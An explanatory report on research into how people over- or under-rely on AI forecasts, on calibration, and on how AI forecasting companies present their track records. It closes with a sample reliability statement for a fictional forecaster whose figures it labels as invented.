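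A calibration record would support a more exact statement, such as "when this system gives 80% on political questions, the event happens about 65% of the time". None of the experiments described here tested such a statement, so they can't show whether readers would correct the 80% themselves, ignore the record, or stop using the forecast.

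## Do people trust AI forecasts more than the record warrants?

Over-trust means relying on an AI system more than its record warrants, so to measure it researchers need to know both what the user does and how accurate the system is. If the system has a much better record than the user on similar questions, replacing the user's own forecast with the system's may be close to the best choice.

### Measuring over-trust

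Researchers usually ask people for their own answer, show them the advice, and then ask for a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common measure called the weight of advice, which is the share of the gap between the first answer and the advice that the person closes. Someone who goes from 40% to 70% after seeing a forecast of 80% has given it a weight of 30/40, or 0.75.

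Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate the person and the system are. The single weight that gives the best Brier score over many questions is

best weight = 1/2 + (U − S) / (2D),

where U is the user's Brier score without advice, S is the system's, and D is the average squared difference between their forecasts. Suppose U is 0.20, S is 0.16 and D is 0.08. The best weight is then 0.75, and using it improves the user's score to 0.155. If the system's score were 0.24 instead, the best weight would be 0.25. A user who still gave the advice a weight of 0.75 would score 0.215, worse than with no advice at all. The same behaviour is earned trust in the first case and over-trust in the second.

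With yes-or-no answers, researchers can compare what people do when the system is right with what they do when it is wrong. In September 2023, 404 American online workers each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything. Some also saw answers based on those of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

| Group | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
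|---|---|---|
| Saw no AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Saw the AI answer | 88.5% | 33.0% |

The AI answers raised accuracy by about 11 points when they were right and lowered it by about 32 points when they were wrong. One reason is that few people checked the AI answers. About 19% of those who had them searched the internet, compared with about 93% of those who didn't. This was over-trust, because half of the AI answers were wrong, but the researchers had chosen the questions to produce that error rate. If people had behaved the same way with a system that was right more than about 75% of the time, they would have done better with it than without it.

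### Confidence that the answers don't justify

Readers often have only the system's words to judge its reliability by. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's estimates of the chance that a model's answer was right with the probabilities that the model computed internally. The 301 participants based their estimates on answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o.

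The models' internal probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. They were also far too confident on multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, so a reader who expected the models' usual performance would have overestimated their accuracy.

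Longer explanations made readers more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. AI forecasters often provide much more text. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040, it gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. Such a list is useful to someone who checks it, but its length alone may also raise confidence.

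This excess confidence did not lead to many worse answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people saw the model's answer before giving their own, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions, so they would have done better to follow it.

Wording has a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". A developer can therefore change how much people rely on a system by changing a few words, without changing its accuracy.

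### Experiments on forecasting

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) gave 991 people an AI assistant and asked them to forecast six quantities for the end of that year, such as the dollar's value in roubles. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo, which was told to follow the methods of superforecasters. Another had the same model, told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast.

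The table shows each assistant's error when the researchers asked it directly, and the average error of each group of users. The scale for the users' errors differs between questions, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Question | Good assistant | Poor assistant | Control users | Users of good assistant | Users of poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
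| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers published in a month | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Overall, the good assistant's users had 24% less error than the control group, and the poor assistant's users had 28% less. The Bitcoin question strongly affected this comparison, partly because many people seem to have confused the network's computing power with Bitcoin's price. Without that question, the reductions were 41% for the good assistant's users and 29% for the poor assistant's users.

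Even a deliberately poor assistant could help, because people could type in any number and some had no idea of the right order of magnitude. For them, a figure that is 57% too high can be a big improvement. The experiment can't show whether either assistant was better than having none, because every group had some kind of AI.

The poor assistant may still have made its group's combined forecasts less accurate. Without the Bitcoin question, the error of the median forecast averaged 0.28 in its group, compared with 0.15 in the control group. Individual users did better on average, but their errors probably went in the same direction and so did not cancel out. This evidence is weak, because the poor assistant's group had the best median forecasts when the Bitcoin question was included.

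Experienced forecasters may be less easily influenced. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. After allowing for movement towards the eventual outcome, it found no clear shift in the crowd's forecasts towards those of language models. But the later forecasts came from early 2023, when probably few people were using AI to forecast, and Spiro compared them with forecasts from models that did not yet exist. The test is therefore weak evidence of how forecasters use AI now.

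### When people trust too little

People also abandon good algorithms. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed some participants a statistical model's forecasts, including its mistakes. Those participants were less willing to bet on the model afterwards, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

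Giving up on a system after its first apparent error is a particular problem with probability forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated system will often seem wrong. If it gives ten independent events an 80% chance each, there is an 89% chance that at least one will not happen, so a user who does this will abandon almost every good system.

People may also ignore advice before they have seen it fail. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI's past accuracy was about 76%. They were right only 50% of the time after seeing its answers, so many must have rejected good advice. The more confident they were beforehand, the less likely they were to accept an answer that contradicted theirs. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people's response to AI advice depended on their confidence and on whether it agreed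 with them.

Alexander predicts that the public will accept a precise figure such as 11% more readily from an AI than from a person, because science fiction has taught people to expect such precision from AIs. Yet he rejected the two treaty forecasts mentioned earlier, which were the first to seriously challenge his views.

People are most likely to trust a forecast too much when they know little about the subject, the answer sounds confident and they can't easily see the system's mistakes. They are more likely to trust it too little when they already have a firm opinion or have just seen the system fail. The same person may accept a poor forecast about an unfamiliar country and reject a good one about their own industry.

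### Why a calibrated number may not help

Suppose an AI forecaster gives a supplier a 60% chance of going bankrupt, and a customer has heard that the supplier is paying its staff late. The customer should raise the 60% if the forecast didn't account for the late payments, but if it did, raising the figure would count the same evidence twice. The customer can't work out which is true from the system's calibration. Calibration means only that about 60% of the events given a 60% chance happen, on average across users who know very different things.

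Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that in some situations no rule a rational user could follow leads to the best decisions, even if the system is perfectly calibrated and events really are more common when the user is more confident. They assume that a rational user never becomes less willing to act when their own confidence and the system's both rise.

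A card game shows how this can happen. A system gives a 55% chance that a card drawn from a pile will be red. Half of the piles with this forecast are 65% red and half are 45% red, so the forecast is calibrated. The game shows the player a few cards from the pile, selected so that the 65% piles look less red than the 45% piles. To do well, the player would have to bet on red when the visible cards look less red, which no sensible person would do without knowing how the cards were selected.

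Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a system human-aligned if, whenever the user and the system are both at least as confident in one set of cases as in another, the event happens at least as often in the first set. A reversal occurs when the event happens less often in the first set. If reversals are no larger than α, apart from a small share of cases, some sensible rule comes close to the best possible decisions. When a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, that rule's average score is at most 2.5α below the best possible, so reversals of two percentage points lower the average score by at most 0.05.

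A developer can achieve alignment through multicalibration, with groups based on the user's own confidence. For example, the developer would check the system's 60% forecasts separately for users who had thought the event unlikely and users who had thought it likely. The developer would need to get each user's estimate before giving the forecast, and have enough settled questions in each group.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 people playing such a card game. Players saw 21 of 65 cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could change their guess after seeing a calibrated AI forecast. One group saw misleading cards of the kind just described. Players whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned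 groups.

The researchers then adjusted the AI's numbers using results from 302 other players. This reduced the largest reversal from 0.20 to 0.12 but increased the share of best guesses by only about two points. They had created the misalignment on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is when people use real forecasts.

### Do the remedies work?

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment in which 72 people predicted whether Americans in a 1994 census sample earned more than $50,000. The AI was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%. When participants could see the AI's confidence, they accepted its answer more often in cases where that confidence was above 80%, but their final answers were not detectably more accurate.

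Knowing when to doubt the AI was of little use, apparently because people and the AI found the same cases hard. Even when the AI was least confident, people did no better on their own. Similarly, when Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at judging the model's answers but did not give better answers themselves.

Doubt is more useful when people can act on it. In the medical experiment, two other groups saw AI answers that expressed doubt half the time. One group saw phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" and got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for people who saw no doubt. This group also searched the internet more often when the AI sounded unsure. The other group saw impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but" and got 68% right, but the difference from 64% could be due to chance.

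But the researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt gave no clue to which answers were wrong. It helped because people were relying too much on a system that was wrong half the time. With a much more accurate system, random doubt would mostly drive people away from correct answers. Users may also not know what a confidence figure means. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants complained that they did not understand how the system arrived at its certainty.

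Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that designs that make people think for themselves, including one that asks for their own answer first, reduced over-reliance on AI, but people liked the most effective designs least. Asking for an answer first isn't enough on its own. Zhang and colleagues asked everyone for a prediction first, and people still couldn't use the AI's confidence to improve their answers. Asking first could also make people trust the AI too little, by giving them an opinion to defend.

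Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the process of making a forecast is often valuable, as well as the final number. Someone who only reads "7%" skips the work of thinking about what could change that number.

Zhang and colleagues told participants after every case whether they and the AI had been right. Yet participants who could not see the AI's confidence accepted its answers about equally often whether it was confident or not, so they had not learned to recognize when it was likely to be wrong.

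Feedback is also a poor way to teach people how confident to be. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that a white blood cell was of a type that can indicate cancer. They learned the right answer after each of 100 images, but their estimates were still far too extreme, with an average calibration slope of about 0.28. They then practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time and finally worked without it.

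Only one version of the AI's output improved novices' calibration much, raising their calibration slope to 0.55. It stated probabilities that were too cautious for such an accurate system. Well-calibrated probabilities did not help, probably because a system that is right 94% of the time has to state near-certainty in most cases, and novices who imitate it become overconfident. A forecasting company would struggle to copy this method, because understated probabilities would mislead customers who need to act on them now. Its users would also have to wait weeks or months for each outcome, while the study's participants saw it at once.

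Alexander also put the question about respiratory infections to Preseen's system, which gave 8.8%, close to FutureSearch's 7%. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because AI models tend to make similar errors. Spiro tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions and found that the errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event surprises every good forecaster. But if the models also share false beliefs, asking a second one will not reveal them.

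None of these experiments tested a system that declines to forecast when it is unsure. In the medical experiment, declining could have helped a great deal on the questions the AI got wrong, which people answered correctly 65% of the time without the AI's answer and 33% of the time with it. But the system would have had to identify which of its answers were likely to be wrong. Declining would have been little use to the people in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, who did worse than the model when they departed from its answers.

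A forecasting system should not refuse to answer merely because its forecast is close to 50%. A calibrated 55% may be the best forecast anyone can make about an event, and it is enough to decide whether to buy insurance that is worth having whenever the risk is above 10%. A better reason to refuse is that the system has no record on comparable questions, so the user can't tell whether its 55% is calibrated.

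## What should a forecasting system tell its users about its reliability?

Users can find out whether a system has a record on comparable questions only if someone publishes it. A useful record includes every forecast, with proof that each was made before the outcome. It also reports results separately by subject and time horizon, gives sample sizes, and includes what outsiders need to recompute the results. The table compares records from a weather service, a forecasting platform, a prediction market and three AI companies against these criteria.

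| Record | Stored in advance | All forecasts counted | Split by subject and horizon | Sample sizes | Outsiders can recompute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Hurricane Center's yearly report | Yes | Yes | By ocean and horizon | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus's track record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kalshi's price history | Yes | Yes | Only by outside researchers | Yes | Yes |
| FutureSearch's own benchmark | No, a backtest | Yes | By type of answer only | Yes | Partly |
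| Tournament ranks of FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen | Yes | Within each tournament | No | From the organizer | Partly |

None of the AI companies' records in the table covers the forecasts that customers pay for.

### What providers publish now

The National Hurricane Center is the best example to follow. Every year it reports its errors at each forecast horizon, and it publishes the forecasts and the final storm tracks. It has the advantages of forecasting the same kind of event every season and having nothing to sell.

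Metaculus also tracks its accuracy in public. Older figures from its track-record page show why the split by horizon matters. The crowd's average Brier score was 0.112 a month before questions settled (1,463 questions), 0.145 a year before (334 questions) and 0.278 five years before (only eight questions). On AI questions a year ahead, it was 0.254, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, but that was on only 13 questions. Metaculus has been careful about such small samples. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, a 2023 review of 64 AI questions, did not claim that the crowd was perfectly calibrated, but added that the data could not show that it wasn't.

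Le used Kalshi's trading data to measure calibration by subject and horizon. But a visitor who sees a political contract priced at 70 cents can't tell from the price that political contracts at that price have paid out more than 70% of the time.

Of the three AI companies, FutureSearch publishes the most detail. Its current benchmark, BTF-3, is a backtest on 2,386 questions that settled after late April 2026. FutureSearch's best system has an average error of 0.116 on a Brier-type scale, with a 95% interval from 0.109 to 0.123. Claude Opus 5 is second, at 0.120 (0.113 to 0.128). The intervals overlap, but the average difference between the two on the same questions is 0.005, which is too large to be chance.

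FutureSearch also shows a reliability diagram and, for an older set of 1,417 questions, Murphy's decomposition. On that set, its system had a calibration error of 0.002, which means its probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 4.5 percentage points. That is good calibration, and users need this kind of evidence.

The weakness is that FutureSearch wrote the questions, built the archive and uses the results to develop its system. It checked for leakage, the main risk, in several ways. For example, it asked Claude Opus 5, which has a May 2026 training cutoff, to pick the winners of five events from that month, and the model got none right. Overfitting is harder to rule out. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) acknowledges that a team can overfit a benchmark it works on, and treats outside tournaments as the "test of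 record".

The benchmark page does not split the results by forecast horizon, although the same article shows that horizon can matter. One version of Claude Opus 4.8 did equally well with two sets of research software on questions 30 days ahead. On questions 60 days ahead, its Brier score was 0.154 with one set and about 0.144 with the other. FutureSearch therefore has the data to split the results this way.

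The system customers use may also differ from the one that produced the track record. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast*, the guide to its paid service, users can choose high or low effort, but the section on the track record does not report results separately for each. The service also never gives a probability below 3% or above 97%. In July, however, Alexander got a forecast of 1% from FutureSearch, so the limits evidently differ between versions or products. A company that wants to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk needs to know these limits.

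Mantic and Preseen rely more on tournament places. Mantic advertised fourth place among 539 human forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup. Preseen's results come from an essay by one of its investors (Agarwal, 2026, *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*). They include first place among 164 bots in autumn 2025, third place among 1,283 entrants in the spring 2026 Cup, and a founder's trading profit of about $1.9 million from a stake of $35. The tournament places are good evidence of accuracy relative to the other entrants, because an outside organizer stored and scored the forecasts.

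A claim that forecasts are calibrated is not evidence that they are. *Preseen*, a profile of the company by the investment firm South Park Commons, describes the company's forecasts as "calibrated probabilities". Agarwal writes that without calibration "the number is decoration", but gives no figure that would let a reader check Preseen's calibration.

Trading results are even harder to interpret. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reports that a simulated portfolio based on its forecasts from August 2025 had beaten the market by an annualized 21% by May 2026. If this was the only portfolio tested, luck is an unlikely explanation. But forecasts that rank companies correctly can make money even if every probability is too high. FutureSearch warns elsewhere that profits also depend on timing, bet size and fees, and that a profitable quarter is weak evidence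 of calibration.

A much smaller service, World Monitor, has published a more candid record. It attaches to each forecast the rule that will settle it, and keeps the original rule if it later makes a correction. Its probabilities come from fixed rules, not a language model. World Monitor had scored only 32 forecasts when it published its results, which it called "a young ledger, not a track record". Its Brier score was 0.111 on 11 cybersecurity questions. On infrastructure questions it was 0.286, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. It disclosed that it had annulled 76 of 87 infrastructure questions. These samples are too small to show how good the system is, but publishing their sizes lets readers see that.

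### How a true record can mislead

A provider can give a false impression by choosing which results to show, even if every number it publishes is correct. Companies usually make that choice themselves, and they earn money from looking accurate.

The simplest way to make a track record look better is to choose the period it covers. A bot that is exactly as good as its nine rivals has a 10% chance of winning one tournament, but a 65% chance of winning at least one of ten. FutureSearch came first in three of eleven short Metaculus tournaments between June and October 2026, and an advertisement could mention only those three. The company's page lists all eleven, including a 17th place out of 407. But the list starts in June, so it omits the spring tournament, in which Metaculus ranked the company's bot 41st because it had answered only 51 of 297 questions. The bot's average score would have placed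 it in the top five, so the omission doesn't make the company look better than it is, but readers of the list can't tell that a tournament is missing.

Entering several bots has a similar effect. Preseen entered two in the spring tournament, and they finished second and fifth. Their average scores were almost identical, and the second-placed bot ranked higher mainly because it answered more questions. In the separate Metaculus Cup, Preseen came third in spring, but Alexander found one of its bots in about 40th place partway through the summer.

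Claims also go out of date. Mantic called its fourth place the best AI result so far, but Preseen placed third a few months later. FutureSearch described its bot as first of 163 in the summer tournament while that tournament was still running, and now lists it as second of 284.

The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the choice of period. Alur and colleagues found that the AIA Forecaster was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, but slightly less accurate than a prediction market on 1,610 harder questions from that market. They reported both results, but an advertiser would be tempted to quote only the first.

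Lightning Rod's *Foresight V4* says that "nothing forecasts better" than the company's new model. The company tested it on popular Polymarket questions from early 2026 that it had filtered for importance, and it gave every model the same background information. The test therefore provides little evidence about systems whose strength is finding information, and another company could also rank first on a test it designed itself.

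Even the weighting of questions can change a ranking. FutureSearch reasonably counts questions with numerical answers three times as much as yes-or-no questions, because they provide more information. Under this rule, GPT-6 Astra ranks fourth and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ranks sixth, but Muse Spark ranks fourth on yes-or-no questions alone.

One event can also account for much of a forecaster's advantage over others. Fortune (2026) reports that much of Kalshi's lead over other forecasters of US interest rates comes from a single Federal Reserve meeting in September 2024. A provider should show such a comparison with and without the most influential event.

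Another choice is when to score a forecast that changes over time. In March 2023, Metaculus's track-record page gave the crowd a Brier score of 0.092 when it scored forecasts at settlement, the default, and 0.126 when it averaged over each question's lifetime. Both figures were correct, but the last forecast before settlement is the easiest because the answer is often obvious by then. It is also of little use to someone who had to decide months earlier.

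Finally, a record can mislead if the provider counts only the forecasts that users saw or that are still online. Suppose a system gives 200 events an 80% chance and 140 of them (70%) happen. If someone removes 25 of the 60 misses, the record becomes 140 out of 175, or exactly 80%. FutureSearch's *Published forecasts* says that users can publish a forecast permanently or withdraw it with one click. The company's list gives the outcomes of two forecasts, and both were good. A 93% forecast came true, and a predicted date was off by six days. Nothing suggests that FutureSearch has hidden any misses, and it presents the list as examples of its product, but such a collection can't serve as a track record.

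An outside organization may publish a figure without checking it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, takes the results on its *BTF-3* page from FutureSearch's own website and says so there. A reader who sees only the chart may mistake it for an independent measurement.

### Rules on stated accuracy

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct requirement. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare the systems' accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds that the instructions must describe the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people.

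These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person is likely to repay a loan, but would not normally cover forecasting elections or export bans. The Act also doesn't specify which measure to use, so a provider could declare the percentage of correct answers, which misled readers of Finley's tornado forecasts, without reporting calibration.

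Medicine has a more detailed standard, but it is not a law. Gary Collins and colleagues published TRIPOD+AI in 2024, a 27-item checklist for articles about clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it report the number of patients and events, and give performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. It lists calibration among the measures to consider. Many medical journals ask authors to follow such checklists. Following one makes a model's weaknesses easier to see, but doesn't mean the model is good.

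In the United States, general consumer law covers accuracy claims about any product. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, hardly better than guessing. According to the FTC, the developers had trained the underlying model mainly to classify academic writing, but Workado marketed it for all kinds of text. Under an order the FTC made final in August 2025, Workado may make accuracy claims only if it has reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence.

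The order came from a settlement and binds only Workado. But its reasoning would apply to a company that tested an AI forecaster on questions about interest rates and advertised the result as its accuracy on political questions. Regulators are also looking at prediction markets. CBS News' *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets* (2026) reports that city lawmakers accuse four of them of deceptive marketing and of targeting young adults.

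### A model statement

Suppose a company sells an AI forecaster called Halyard, and a food importer asks whether a certain government will ban grain exports by the end of April 2027, about five months away. Halyard could show this line:

> We forecast a 70% chance of a grain export ban by 30 April 2027. Of 120 similar forecasts of 65–75%, 78 came true (65%; plausible range 55–74%).

"Similar" links to a page with the full record. All its figures are invented.

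| Heading | Text |
|---|---|
| Version | Halyard 2.1, in use since 1 March 2026. The results do not apply to other versions. Last update: 1 December 2026. |
| Questions | All 1,500 test questions with deadlines from March to November 2026. An outside firm chose them and stored every forecast before the outcome. It settled 1,440 and annulled 60 because of unclear wording or missing evidence. |
| Politics, up to 6 months ahead | 620 questions. Forecasts averaged 38%, and 36% of the events happened. The Brier score was 28% better than that of the previous year's base rate. |
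| Economics, up to 6 months ahead | 540 questions. Forecasts averaged 41%, and 40% of the events happened. The Brier score was 22% better than that of the base rate. |
| Technology, up to 3 months ahead | 280 questions. Forecasts averaged 38%, but only 29% of the events happened. These forecasts have been too high. The Brier score was 9% better than that of the base rate. |
| Never tested | All other subjects, longer horizons, and questions about what would happen if someone made a particular decision. |
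| When Halyard declines | Halyard gives no probability for anything under "Never tested", for questions that nobody could settle, or when insiders probably know the answer already. It explains the reason and, where possible, gives the base rate. |
| Check the results | A file with every forecast, its date and time, the outcome and the source. |

The range in the short line keeps readers from taking 65% as exact. If the 120 questions were independent, the range would be 56% to 73%. Some concern the same events, so Halyard treats them as about 100 independent questions, which widens the range slightly. Since the range includes 70%, there is no clear reason in the record to change the forecast. If the range excluded 70%, the company should correct Halyard's political forecasts and test the correction on new questions, instead of leaving each customer to do the arithmetic. The company should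 now correct Halyard's technology forecasts and test them in the same way.

The page counts questions by deadline because a question such as "Will the ban come by June?" can settle as "yes" in March, but as "no" only at the end of June. If a provider counted questions as they settled, it would include too many events that happened, and its forecasts would look too low. Users also need to know how many questions were annulled, because a provider could otherwise hide embarrassing misses by annulling the questions.

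An outside firm chooses the test questions so that Halyard's developers can't favour easy ones. Customers can use the downloadable file to define "similar" more narrowly, for example by selecting only questions about trade. Neither measure ensures that the test questions resemble the ones customers ask. The company could check whether they do by comparing the subjects and time horizons of the two sets, without revealing any customer's question.

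Under the rule on declining, Halyard would have had to turn down the importer's original question if it had been about a ban within two years. Companies may dislike turning customers away, but some already screen questions when their own money is at stake. In a guide to finding profitable trades, FutureSearch rejects markets where insiders probably know the outcome, such as those on reality shows recorded in advance.

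### Which parts have evidence from users

Researchers have tested several parts of the short line, though mostly in weather forecasts. The road-salting game supports giving a numerical probability, and Joslyn's experiments support adding the chance of "no". The evidence that a numerical range hardly lowers trust comes from tests of statements of fact rather than forecasts.

The system's record on similar questions is the most important part to include, but this is a reasonable idea without direct evidence behind it. The closest evidence is discouraging: people who knew that an AI had been right about 76% of the time still rejected much of its good advice. A record on similar forecasts may work better because it is more specific than an overall accuracy figure. It could also confuse readers, who would have to interpret 70%, 65% and a range together.

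The version, the list of untested subjects and the rule on declining also haven't been tested on users. The version and the downloadable file can be useful even if most users don't read them, because a few journalists, competitors or large customers can check the results for everyone else. But the list of untested subjects protects only the people who notice it, which is a reason to make Halyard decline questions on those subjects instead of relying on a warning.

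A provider could test within days whether the short line about the system's record helps users, by using questions whose outcomes are already known. It would show people forecasts from a system with a known error, such as one whose 80% forecasts came true 65% of the time, and pay them according to the results of their decisions. Half would see only the probability, and half would also see the line about the record. If the line helps, the second group should earn more than the first with the miscalibrated system and no less with a well-calibrated one.
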